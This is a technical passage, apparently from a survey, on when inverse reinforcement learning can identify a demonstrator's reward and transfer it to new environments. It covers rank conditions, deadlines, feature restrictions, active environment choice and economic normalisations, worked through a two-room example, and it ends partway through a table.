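The ant trained on AIRL's reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored far higher than the alternatives, but less than half as high as an ant trained on the true reward. The restriction also lowered scores when the dynamics stayed the same. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward, about the same as the demonstrator, and 891.9 with a state-only one. This may be because the true reward there depends partly on the action, which a state-only reward can't represent.

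Later criticism concerned both the theory and the results. The proof assumes that all the states an agent can move to from s must have the same v. This is right for deterministic dynamics, but if the next state is random, only the average v after each action has to match. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the agent has a single action that can lead to any state. All states are linked, but the agent has no choices, so its behavior reveals nothing about the reward. A second action with the same random effect would not help. Cao and colleagues show that linking all the states is the right condition if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

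Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list several later studies in which AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, but defend the method. They argue that AIRL identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the transition matrix averaged over the demonstrator's actions. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same condition in place of decomposability. Random transition matrices satisfy this condition with high probability when there are many states, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to unstable training. They recommend one reinforcement learning algorithm for inferring the reward and another for using it.

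Training may well be part of the problem, but the rank condition doesn't show that the theory is sound. If both buttons send the agent to a random room, every entry of P is 0.5 and P − I has rank 1, as required for two states. Yet the agent presses both buttons equally often whatever its reward. Averaging over actions discards the differences between their effects, which are what matter here.

### A fixed reward and a deadline

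A deadline can replace the second environment even if the reward depends on the action. Suppose the task lasts a fixed number of steps, the reward function is the same at every step, and the agent gets no extra reward for the room it ends in. At the last step the agent has no future to consider, so its choice probabilities depend only on the immediate reward for each action. One step earlier, they also depend on the reward it expects at the last step, and so on. The observer effectively sees an agent pursue the same goal while planning different numbers of steps ahead.

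In environment A, the true demonstrator presses "switch" in room 1 with probability 0.62 at every step except the last, where the probability is 0.5. Under the false reward, only the last probability differs. It is 0.73, so the last step rules out the false reward. The last step also shows that the true demonstrator doesn't care about the buttons themselves, so its preference one step earlier must come from the value of the rooms. Two steps are enough, even if every demonstration starts in room 1.

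Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) worked out when restricting the reward is enough to identify it for soft-optimal agents with deterministic dynamics, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In this setting, the demonstrations determine the total reward of each possible path, up to a constant for each starting state. Each path gives one linear equation for the unknown rewards. The coefficients are the number of times the path visits each state-action pair, with visits discounted if γ is below 1. The observer therefore needs enough paths whose equations are linearly independent.

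Whether there are enough depends on the lengths of the cycles, which are routes that return to their starting point. Suppose an agent in room 1 can go to room 2 or room 3, and must return to room 1 from either. Every cycle then has an even length, and the agent is in room 1 at every second step whatever it does. Adding c to all rewards in room 1 and subtracting c/γ from those in the other two rooms changes every path of the same length by the same amount, so the observer cannot determine c under any deadline. If room 3 leads to room 2 instead of room 1, there is a cycle of length 3 (1 → 3 → 2 → 1) as well as one of length 2, and the agent can choose how often it visits room 1 before the deadline. The observer can then identify the reward.

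In general, if the agent can get from any state and action to any other, some horizon identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. Kim and colleagues show that a horizon of at least 2T₀ is long enough, where T₀ is a number of steps after which the agent could be at any state and action. Cao and colleagues show that d + RR' steps are also enough if the agent can reach every state within d steps and two cycles from the starting state have lengths R and R' with no common factor above 1. For the three rooms, this gives 1 + 2·3 = 7 steps.

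An action that leaves the agent where it is creates a cycle of length 1, which is enough to meet the cycle-length condition for identifying the reward. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to know what a mouse likes to build a maze in which the mouse can stay in place.

These results can fail when the dynamics are random. If every action leads to a random state, an agent with one favourite state acts exactly like an indifferent one. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random dynamics when the number of actions with independent effects again equals the number of possible next states, and they allow any known reward at the end. Shehab and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for the general case. On a grid of 25 cells with slightly unreliable moves and 15 steps, they could identify the reward up to a constant from one policy. They could not do so after removing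 the chance of staying in the same cell, or after putting the agent inside a strip that it could leave but never re-enter.

### Rewards built from known features

A stronger restriction assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + … + w_d f_d(s,a), with only the weights unknown. The features might be the distance to a charging station or the money spent on an order. A false reward can then fit the demonstrations only if it differs from the true one by a shaping term that is also a weighted sum of the features.

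Suppose the reward in environment A is a weighted sum of two features, being in room 2, with values (0, 0, 1, 1), and pressing "switch", with values (0, 1, 0, 1). No nonzero weighted sum of these features is a shaping term, so the observer can recover both weights exactly from this one environment, including how much an agent dislikes walking, if it does. The observer can also recover the constant that usually stays unknown, because no weighted sum of these features adds the same nonzero number everywhere.

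Theorem 7 of Rolland and colleagues combines this restriction with a second environment. It extends their matrix for two environments with a second set of rows that contains the features:

| | Value in first environment | Value in second environment | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of rows | I − γT_a | I − γ'T'_a | 0 |
| Second set of rows | I − γT_a | 0 | f_a |

Each action a has one such pair of blocks, and f_a lists the features of that action in every state. If some combination of the d features is constant, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| + d − 1. If no combination is constant and the rank is 2|S| + d, the observer can recover the reward exactly.

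Rolland and colleagues tested this on a standard economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital k and its productivity z, each with 20 levels, which gives 400 states. The action is one of 20 investment rates a. Capital wears out at a rate δ, so next period's capital is k' = (1 − δ)k + ak. Productivity changes at random, and the firm can't influence it. The two environments differ in the volatility of productivity, which is 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other.

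Without features, the matrix has rank 552, but identification up to a constant requires rank 2·400 − 1 = 799. As with the shopkeeper and the weather, the observer can't determine how much the firm likes high productivity for its own sake, but this accounts for only 20 of the 248 undetermined numbers. Many others arise because capital moves the same way in both environments, so any function of capital alone gives the same shaping term in both.

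The true reward is a weighted sum of three features: output, z·(k')^θ, where θ sets how quickly returns diminish; the capital left after wear, (1 − δ)k; and investment, ak. The weights are 1, 1 and −1, since output and capital are valuable and investment costs money. With these features the rank is 803 (2·400 + 3), and the method recovered the weights exactly.

The rank makes this exact recovery look more robust than it is. In the model's equations, k' is the sum of the second and third features, so the shaping term k − γk' is a weighted sum of the same two features at any volatility. With γ = 0.9 and wear of 10 percent, a firm with weights of 1, 1.21 and −1.9 would invest exactly as the true firm does, because the extra cost of investing comes back later as extra reward for holding capital. The rank should therefore be at most 802. The extra 1 presumably comes from the computer version,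 which allows only 20 levels of capital and so can't follow the equation for k' exactly. Two firms with different discount factors would remove the ambiguity in the equations.

Rolland and colleagues also used the unidentified reward, inferred without features, to predict the firm's investment in a third environment with a volatility of 0.6. The prediction matched the firm's true policy. Capital moves the same way there as in the first two environments, so the undetermined functions of capital don't affect the prediction. They could affect it if capital wore out faster in the new environment.

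### When the restriction is wrong

Data from a single environment can't confirm any of these restrictions. Suppose that an agent in environment A has the reward (1, 2, 1, 0). An observer who assumes a state-only reward will infer (0, 0, 1, 1), which fits every action, and a longer log will only make the observer more certain of it. The observer will then mispredict what the agent does in environment B and which room the agent would rather start in.

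One argument for restricting the reward to states is that the data could have refuted the restriction and didn't. On the 25-cell grid, most action-dependent rewards would fail at least one of the 51 checks. Those that pass differ from a state-only reward by a shaping term that depends on the environment's transition probabilities, and it would be an odd coincidence for someone's preferences to follow that pattern. The argument is reasonable for a large environment but weak for the two rooms, where a habit of pressing certain buttons can pass the only check.

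A deadline provides more checks, because a single reward has to explain the policy at every step. But the observer also has to know what the agent expects to happen at the end. If the demonstrator gets an extra 2 points for being in room 2 when time runs out, and the observer doesn't know this, the inferred reward is exactly (1, 2, 1, 0), and it fits every step of a task of any length. If the demonstrator doesn't know that there is a deadline, it presses "switch" in room 1 with probability 0.62 right up to the last step, and the observer infers that it likes pressing buttons. An experimenter can avoid both problems by announcing the deadline and making sure that nothing depends on where the subject ends up, but someone studying old records can't.

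The usual mistake in choosing features is to leave one out. Shehab and colleagues show that if no weighted sum of the features explains the policy, the set of rewards that fit is empty, so the observer discovers the mistake. The firm's policy supplies 400·19 = 7,600 independent numbers in each environment, and three weights will rarely fit them all by accident. An omitted feature goes unnoticed if it looks like a shaping term plus a combination of the other features, and the weights on those features then include its effect. Economists can also defend their choice of features because output, capital and investment all appear in a firm's accounts.

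### What the restrictions buy when goals vary

The proof that more goals don't help relies on adding the same shaping term to every agent's reward. If all the rewards depend only on the state and the environment passes the test of Corollary 3, that term must be a constant. The observer can then identify each agent's goal from that agent's demonstrations in a single environment. On the 25-cell grid, each new goal adds 25 unknowns instead of 100, and the observer still gets 75 numbers from the agent's policy. In the two rooms, the observer learns that a step in room 2 is worth 1 more than a step in room 1 to one agent and 1 less to the other. With known features, each new goal adds only one unknown per feature weight.

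*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this idea to many tasks at once. It keeps AIRL's split between reward and shaping so that each reward can carry over to new dynamics, and it gives the reward term g a description of the task as an extra input so that one network can represent many goals. The split requires AIRL's assumptions to hold for every task.

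However, adding goals does little to test the restriction. If two agents in A have the false rewards from before, (1, 2, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 0, −1), each passes the check for a state-only reward. The observer will be wrong about both in the same way, and a hundred more agents with the same preference for certain buttons would also pass.

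## What a new environment requires

An observer who has not identified the reward up to a constant may still be able to predict what the demonstrator would do in a new environment. Suppose the observer has watched the demonstrator only in environment B, where neither button does anything, and wants to predict its behaviour in an environment where both buttons always take it to the other room. The observer doesn't know which room the demonstrator prefers. But the choice of button doesn't affect where the demonstrator goes in either environment, so every reward that fits its behaviour in B gives the right prediction.

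Rolland and colleagues show in Theorem 11 that a reward inferred from soft-optimal demonstrators in two environments is certain to give the optimal policy in a third if and only if a demonstrator in the third would reveal nothing further about the reward. If every reward that fits the first two policies gives the same policy in the third environment, observing that policy rules out none of them. If two of these rewards give different policies there, a demonstrator would rule out at least one of them, and an observer who had picked that one would have acted wrongly.

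The test compares two ranks. Let M₁₂ be the matrix from the rank condition for the two observed environments and M₁₂₃ the larger one that also includes the new environment. The reward transfers if and only if

rank M₁₂ = rank M₁₂₃ − |S|.

Every shaping term that the observed environments have in common must also be a shaping term of the new one. If the observer has seen only one environment, its shaping terms must be identical to those of the new one, because the shaping terms of any environment form an |S|-dimensional space. They are identical for B and the environment where both buttons switch rooms, but not for A and B.

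### Any wind from four demonstrators

Rolland and colleagues tried the condition on a windy gridworld. The agent moves around a grid, and the wind pushes it one cell further in one of four directions. The current wind is part of the state, which gives 400 states for 100 cells. A random draw sets the next wind, with probabilities that differ between environments. Since nobody can influence the wind, no number of demonstrators identifies the reward up to a constant. Each new demonstrator narrowed the reward down until there were four, and further ones added nothing. A reward inferred from those four, though visibly different from the true one, gave the optimal policy under wind probabilities that none of the four had faced. (The firm-investment model passed the same test.)

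Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four comes from the number of wind directions, and a short calculation supports this. Two kinds of false reward fit the demonstrations whatever the wind probabilities are. One adds a bonus for a particular wind, which the agent can't influence. The other adds a shaping term built from a function of the cell alone, which fits because the current wind and the chosen action determine the next cell. All other shaping terms involve an average over the next wind, which is linear in the four wind probabilities. Any other false reward therefore fails in at least one of four environments, provided that no environment's set of wind probabilities is a weighted sum of the others. The two kinds that always fit leave 103 of the 1,600 numbers in the reward undetermined.

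A similar result holds when two demonstrators act in the same environment with different discount factors. By Corollary 12 of Rolland and colleagues, any reward that fits both also predicts the behavior of a demonstrator with any other discount factor, as long as one action commutes with all the others, meaning that the agent can take it before or after any other action with the same result. An action that changes nothing always qualifies. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the ordinary grid, moving left and then right beside a wall is not the same as moving right and then left, but the predictions were still correct.

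### Environments that are almost the same

Both rank tests give yes-or-no answers, which can mislead an observer with a finite log. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1. The demonstrator gets a reward of 1 for each step in state 1, with γ = 0.9. In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In the second, the probability of moving to state 0 is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by β.

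The pair of environments passes the rank test for any β above zero, but an observer could still infer the opposite of the true reward, with −1 instead of 1 for each step in state 1. In the first environment, this reversed reward predicts the right behaviour because the agent has no influence there. In the second, with β = 0.01, the demonstrator takes the unusual action with probability 0.498, and the reversed reward predicts 0.502. The observer would need about 50,000 visits to state 0 to tell these probabilities apart. In a third environment, where the agent's choices matter, an agent with the reversed reward loses about 4.81 in value, where the rewards can add up to at most 10.

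Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of the angle between the two environments' shaping terms. In the two rooms, a reward is a point in four-dimensional space, and the shaping terms of each environment form a plane in that space. Any two of these planes share the line of constant rewards. A pair that shares only that line passes the rank test, even if the planes are nearly parallel. Small errors in the estimated policies turn each plane of candidate rewards into a thin slab, and two nearly parallel slabs overlap over a long distance.

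With more states, it takes several angles, called the principal angles, to describe how two such spaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest such angle among directions at right angles to those already chosen. The first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The second is zero exactly when the pair fails the rank test.

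Theorem 3.10 of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour uses the second angle, θ, to bound the loss in any new environment. If both demonstrators' policies are within ε of optimal for the inferred reward, that loss is at most ε/(C·sin²(θ/2)), where C depends on the problem but not on θ.

| Environment paired with A | θ | 1/sin²(θ/2) |
|---|---|---|
| A with a "switch" that fails one time in ten | 1.2° | 8,800 |
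| B | 27° | 19 |
| A with the two controls swapped | 53° | 5 |

All three pairs pass the rank test, but the guarantee for the first is hundreds of times weaker than for the other two, and all three guarantees are weak in absolute terms. For soft-optimal demonstrators, 1/C includes a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than λ, that factor alone is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this is a worst case and leave open how far one can improve it.

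They also show that a reward learned from a single demonstrator transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the original. The *largest* principal angle between the old and new environments has to be small, because any ambiguous direction could cause errors. For example, the false reward (1, 2, 1, 0) fits perfectly in A. If "switch" starts to fail one time in ten, then under the false reward the agent would press it in room 1 with probability 0.63, compared with 0.62 for the true demonstrator. The gap is much wider in B, where the switch always fails. They showed earlier that transfer is exact for every small change in the dynamics only if the observer knows the reward up to a constant.

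In the experiment, two demonstrators crossed a gridworld, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. Stronger winds made the environments differ more and increased the second angle. The inferred reward then came closer to the true one and transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

### Choosing where to watch next

If the observer can choose the environments, it should choose ones that complement those it has already seen. Amin and Singh's greedy algorithm does this for strictly optimal demonstrators. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives a method for demonstrators who sometimes err. The observer keeps a probability distribution over rewards that depend only on the state. For each available environment, it finds the smallest expected loss any policy can achieve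 under this distribution. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that loss is largest.

The learner could move the walls of a maze that had three goals and several strips of lava, and it saw two demonstrations in each layout it chose. After three layouts, it had located all the goals and lava strips. A learner that saw demonstrations in only one fixed layout found just the nearest goal, because the demonstrator never went anywhere else.

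Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested the idea on larger control problems, using a version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning that fits one reward to several environments. Every method learned from 50 demonstrations. The scores below are for new environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copied policy |
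|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| Half-cheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and swimmer tasks, but in the other two, several random environments did at least as well. On the swimmer, a copied policy did better than every policy derived from an inferred reward, because the changes in gravity and body shape hardly affected the best way to swim.

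This method has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for a different rule, assuming a soft-optimal demonstrator whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They measure the information in an environment by how much a small change in the reward would change the demonstrator's policy there. This measure is the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal value with respect to the weights. Adding a shaping term doesn't change the policy, so demonstrations in that environment carry no information about the term.

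The learner adds up the information from all demonstrations so far. For every direction in which the reward could change, it divides the information that one more round in a given environment would add by the information it already has. The largest ratio is the environment's information gain. Suppose the learner has spent ten rounds in A and one in B. Another round in A can add at most a tenth to the information in any direction. Only B provides information about the shaping terms of A, so another round in B would double the information about those terms. The gains are 0.1 and 1, so the learner should choose B.

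Villin and colleagues prove that once the learner has enough data, the loss from using the inferred reward in an environment is at most that environment's information gain times a factor that is the same for all environments. This is a graded version of Theorem 11. If the learner would gain little information from another demonstration in an environment, the inferred reward already works well there.

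The information gain depends on the demonstrator's reward, which the learner doesn't know, so the method has two phases. In the first, the learner goes through the available environments in turn until its estimate of the reward is roughly right. In the second, it uses this estimate to calculate each environment's gain and always picks the environment with the largest.

After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the largest loss in any of the available environments is at most of the order of

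d* · d_U / (nm),

leaving out logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that at least one available environment can reveal, and d* is a similar number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The bound assumes that the first phase takes up no more than half of the rounds and that m is not too large. The number of available environments affects only the length of the first phase. If the learner keeps taking the environments in turn, the corresponding guarantee has the number of environments in place of d_U, because a learner with 99 redundant environments and one informative one wastes 99 rounds in 100.

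For an environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term that does not shrink with more demonstrations. This term measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. It is positive if A is the only available environment and B is the new one, and zero if the available environments together reveal everything about the reward that matters in the new one.

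#### Experiments with up to 100 environments

Villin and colleagues first generated sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In some sets, the environments all differed from each other by similar amounts. In others, some environments were much further from the rest. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table gives each method's largest loss in any of them, multiplied by 100.

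| Method | Evenly different set | Unevenly different set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the first round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after going through all in turn | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| All environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one fixed environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

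Seeing more than one environment made the biggest difference in the even sets, where the learner's method of choosing them mattered little. In the uneven sets, choosing environments actively cut the loss by about a third compared with cycling through them in turn. In both kinds of set, a reward inferred from a single environment did worse than a copied policy, so inferring a reward does not in itself help when the ambiguity is large.

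The angles between pairs of environments would not have predicted these results. The second angle averaged less than 2° in the even sets and about 33° in the uneven ones, yet the rewards from the even sets transferred far better. Two environments can leave a direction in reward space almost ambiguous and a third can resolve it, so pairwise angles omit much of the information in a set of ten environments.

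The second experiment used 100 mazes with 49 cells and the same start and three goals. Active choice from the first round needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. The two-phase version caught up after about 60. In all these tests, the first phase, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse. A variant that fixed the whole sequence of mazes in advance did worse than taking turns, so the benefit in the mazes came from reacting to what the demonstrator did.

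#### Why unsolvable mazes help

In about a third of these mazes, walls cut the start off from every goal, and the active learner often chose them. Such mazes are informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable environments "yield no information at all". A soft-optimal demonstrator who can't reach any goal chooses every action equally often, so the learner can infer that no reachable cell and no action has a reward of its own. When the same demonstrator heads left in a solvable maze, the learner can then conclude that the demonstrator wants what lies to the left and doesn't simply like moving left. The broken switch in environment B lets the learner draw the same kind of conclusion about the two rooms.

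The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state, which rules out a demonstrator who likes pressing a particular button for its own sake. Even under this assumption, an unsolvable maze can show which reachable cells are harmless. Their selection rule also avoids such mazes, because no policy can lose much reward in a maze that offers none. Villin and colleagues include the entropy term in the loss, so an agent that keeps pressing a useless button is counted as making a mistake, and a maze with no reachable goals can expose an error in the inferred reward.

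### One source and one target

Often the observer can't choose its environments and has demonstrations from a single source, such as a test track, but needs a policy for a single target, such as city streets. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) give finite-sample guarantees for this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One demonstrator leaves |S| numbers in the reward undetermined, so they choose a policy, called the anchor, and stipulate its average one-step reward in every state. Exactly one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations meets this stipulation.

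Hao and colleagues solve the equations for the source and target environments together, instead of estimating this reward from the source data and then treating it as known when computing the target policy. In the two-stage procedure, any error in the estimated reward carries over into the target policy. Solving the equations together lets the source estimate adjust to the target problem. To first order, the remaining error in solving the source equations then no longer affects the target values, although sampling error in both environments still does. They prove bounds on the error in the target values and on the resulting loss, and tests on a simulator of sepsis treatment gave results in line with the theory. The bounds require the source data to cover the situations the agent will meet in the target environment.

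These guarantees apply to the reward that the convention selects, which is exactly the demonstrator's own if the stipulated averages are true of the demonstrator. If the averages are false, more data brings the estimate closer to the wrong reward. Suppose, for example, that the observer watches the demonstrator in A and stipulates that pressing a button at random brings an average reward of 0 in each room. The selected reward is (−0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), which rewards the agent for pressing its usual buttons. If the controls then swap effects, the predicted probability of "switch" in room 1 is still 0.62, the same as if the observer had simply copied the policy, but the demonstrator now chooses it with probability 0.38.

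### Counterfactuals in economics

Economists have long used conventions of this kind, which they call normalisations. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic* (2025) traces the need for them to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 proof that choice probabilities alone do not identify payoffs. The usual normalisation sets the payoff of one action to zero in every state. This can change the counterfactuals, which are predictions of what people would do under different conditions, so it is not a harmless choice of units.

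If we set the reward for "stay" to zero in both rooms, the reward that fits the demonstrator in A is (0, 1, 0, −1). The agent receives 1 for entering room 2 and loses 1 for leaving it. The table gives the probability of "switch" in room 1 after various changes.

| Change | True reward | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| An extra 1 for every step in room 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All payoffs in room 2 halved | 0.56 | 0.65 |
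| The switch breaks (environment B) | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Adding a known amount to the payoffs is safe, because the two rewards still differ by the same shaping term. Halving the payoffs in room 2 is unsafe. The real demonstrator would visit room 2 less often because it is less attractive. In the normalised model, however, the change halves the penalty for leaving, so an economist using that model would wrongly predict more visits, even though it fitted all past behaviour perfectly. A change in the dynamics is safe only if it passes the test in Theorem 11.

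The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) credits Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) with working out how normalisations affect such predictions. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) extended the analysis to virtually every counterfactual that economists ask about when a single agent makes the decisions. In 2017, the same three economists found that the additive change that was safe with one agent is no longer safe when two firms compete, because each firm's behaviour is part of the other's environment. A subsidy of a known amount to the first firm changes what that firm does, and so changes the dynamics that the second firm faces. The economist then needs to predict the second firm's behaviour under new dynamics, and its reaction affects the first firm in turn.

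*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) turns this into a general test. If two rewards fit the data equally well but give different predictions, the data cannot always determine the prediction, even if a study reports a single number after normalising. An economist can apply the test by repeating the calculation with another normalisation, though getting the same prediction from both doesn't prove that every normalisation would give it. If the predictions differ, the economist should report a range.

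### Acting on an ambiguous reward

An agent must still act in the new environment, and a range of predictions doesn't determine what it should do. Most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the demonstrations and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this choice is unjustified and that these methods don't estimate the possible loss. They propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the rewards that fit.

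Suppose an observer has seen demonstrations only in A, and two candidate rewards remain, the true reward (0, 0, 1, 1) and the button-pressing reward (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). In the new environment, the controls have swapped effects and the agent starts in room 1. Ignoring entropy, the best plan for the true reward is to press "stay", which now leads to room 2, and remain there. This plan is worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under the button-pressing reward. The best plan for the button-pressing reward is to press "switch" in room 1 forever, which is worth 1 under that reward and 0 under the true one. An agent that chooses between the two plans by tossing a coin has an expected loss of 0.5 whichever reward is right, and no other policy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

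Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest guaranteed loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. It is 0.5 here, but it would be zero for imitating the demonstrator in A, where the two candidates lead to the same policy. If it is too large, the observer needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee. When the task is to report a reward rather than to act, the most robust answer may lie in the middle of the candidates and therefore not fit the demonstrations at all.

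Planning for the worst case can be too cautious. It also requires the observer to choose a limit on how large rewards can be, since otherwise the worst case is infinitely bad. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead has the agent minimise its average loss over the rewards that fit the demonstrations. If we leave out entropy, a policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy that does best on average is the optimal policy for the average reward.

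The average depends on how the observer weights the candidates, and equal weights can make some policies more likely than others before the observer sees any demonstrations. Suppose that in environment A we draw each of the four rewards uniformly between −1 and 1. Pressing "stay" in both rooms is then the optimal policy 14 percent of the time, and each of the other three policies is optimal 29 percent of the time. Lazzati and Metelli construct weights that avoid this bias and derive a formula for the resulting average reward, which the observer can estimate from the demonstrations alone. In the example with two candidates, equal weights leave the agent indifferent between the two plans. With a weight of 0.6 on the true reward, the agent goes to room 2 and stays there, but the observer would need other information to choose that weight, because the demonstrations in A fit both candidates equally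 well.

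## Telling tasks apart from states and actions alone

An observer with unlabelled logs may want to know which come from the same task before inferring a reward. States and actions are often enough for this, but they reflect a change of goal only if the agent acts on the goal. A change of dynamics shows up in the next states regardless of who is acting.

### Where a task leaves its trace

Let m stand for the task. The probability of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, is

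P(τ|m) = p(s₀) · Π π(a_t|s_t, m) · T(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t, m),

where the product runs over the time steps. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, use this formula with m only in the policy, because they assume that all tasks share their dynamics. The evidence for task 1 over task 2 is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If both tasks start in the same way, it is

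Σ log [π(a_t|s_t, 1) / π(a_t|s_t, 2)] + Σ log [T(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t, 1) / T(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t, 2)].

Neither sum includes the reward, so the reward can affect the trajectory only through the choices of an agent that knows it or receives it along the way.

If the agent ignores the task, like a robot that explores at random, the first sum is zero. The second sum still grows as the log gets longer if the dynamics differ between the tasks. If only the goals differ, both sums are zero, so every trajectory is equally probable under both tasks and no amount of data changes the odds. A demonstrator who pursues the goal makes the first sum nonzero, so the observer can recognise the goal from the actions.

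In the two rooms, one press of "switch" shows whether the agent is in environment A or environment B, because the agent moves in only one of them. An agent that tosses a coin at each step takes two steps on average to press it. A log in which the agent only presses "stay" contains no evidence about which environment it is in.

Separating "likes room 2" from "likes room 1" in environment A takes longer. An agent that likes room 2 heads for it with probability 0.62, and an agent that likes room 1 heads for room 2 with probability 0.38. Each step towards room 2 therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "likes room 2" by 0.62/0.38 ≈ 1.65, and each step towards room 1 divides them by the same number. Measured in nats (units of natural logarithm), each step raises or lowers the log odds by about 0.5. If the agent really likes room 2, the average gain is 0.62·0.5 − 0.38·0.5 ≈ 0.12 nats per step.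 Odds of 20 to 1 require log 20 ≈ 3 nats, or about 25 steps on average, but after 25 steps the evidence still favours the wrong goal about one time in ten.

These numbers depend on the example. If each agent cared five times as much about its favourite room, two steps would usually be enough. Dynamics can also be hard to tell apart. If the only difference is that "switch" always works in one version and fails one time in ten in the other, an observer of the working version needs to see about 28 presses of it to reach odds of 20 to 1. In environment B, where the agents press both buttons equally often, no observer could use a log to tell the two goals apart.

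### Acting without seeing rewards

The same argument limits what an agent can achieve when it has to work out its own task. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train one agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In *Task aware dreamer for task generalization in reinforcement learning*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that if tasks differ only in their rewards, an agent whose choices depend only on past states and actions has the same distribution of trajectories in every task. Its average score across tasks therefore equals its score in a single task whose reward is the average of all the rewards.

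Suppose an agent starts in room 1 of environment A, and the task is equally likely to reward room 1 or room 2. The average reward is 0.5 in both rooms, so every policy that ignores rewards has a value of 1 (leaving out entropy). An agent that remembers its rewards learns the task from the first reward and can reach 1.25. An agent that knows the task in advance gets 1.5.

Ying and colleagues compared Dreamer, an established method whose memory holds only states and actions, with their own method, whose memory also holds rewards and is trained to predict the current task. The table gives average scores on simulated control tasks. Where they tested both versions of their method, it gives the better score.

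| Tasks | Dreamer | Task Aware Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole, with frequent or rare rewards | 974 | 999 |
| Run or flip, forwards or backwards | 241 | 589 |
| Run at a new target speed | 3 | 910 |
| Run with a new body mass | 712 | 738 |

Dreamer did well at balancing the pole because the best actions are the same in both tasks, but it did badly when the goals conflicted. The small gap when body mass varied fits the idea that a change in dynamics is visible in the states, although it could also mean that one way of running works for every mass.

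Remembering rewards accounts for only part of the improvement. In another test the tasks used three different robots, and the agent could see from the images which one it was controlling. Dreamer still scored only 299, compared with 555 for the new method. Ying and colleagues also found that adding rewards to Dreamer's memory helped, but less than their full method did. Remembering rewards also doesn't help if the first one arrives after the agent has made the choice that matters.

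### One task or two?

A related problem had already come up in logs that do contain rewards. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) studies how to train an agent to explore new tasks using only the records of other agents, each of which learned a single task. Suppose one record shows an agent staying in room 2 and getting a reward of 1 at every step, and another shows an agent staying in room 1 and getting the same reward. The records could come from two tasks with different goals or from one task that rewards both rooms.

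Dorfman and colleagues call this MDP ambiguity, after the Markov decision process. The data are ambiguous if a single combination of rewards and dynamics, with two different policies, could have produced the records of two different tasks. They prove that the data are unambiguous if, for every pair of tasks, the records of both include some state and action for which the rewards or the transition probabilities differ between the tasks. In the example, a single visit to room 1 by the first agent would be enough, because it would get no reward there.

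Problems therefore differ in what changes between tasks and in whether agents in different tasks visit the states where that change is visible.

| | Agents in all tasks visit the informative places | Each agent visits mainly its own |
|---|---|---|
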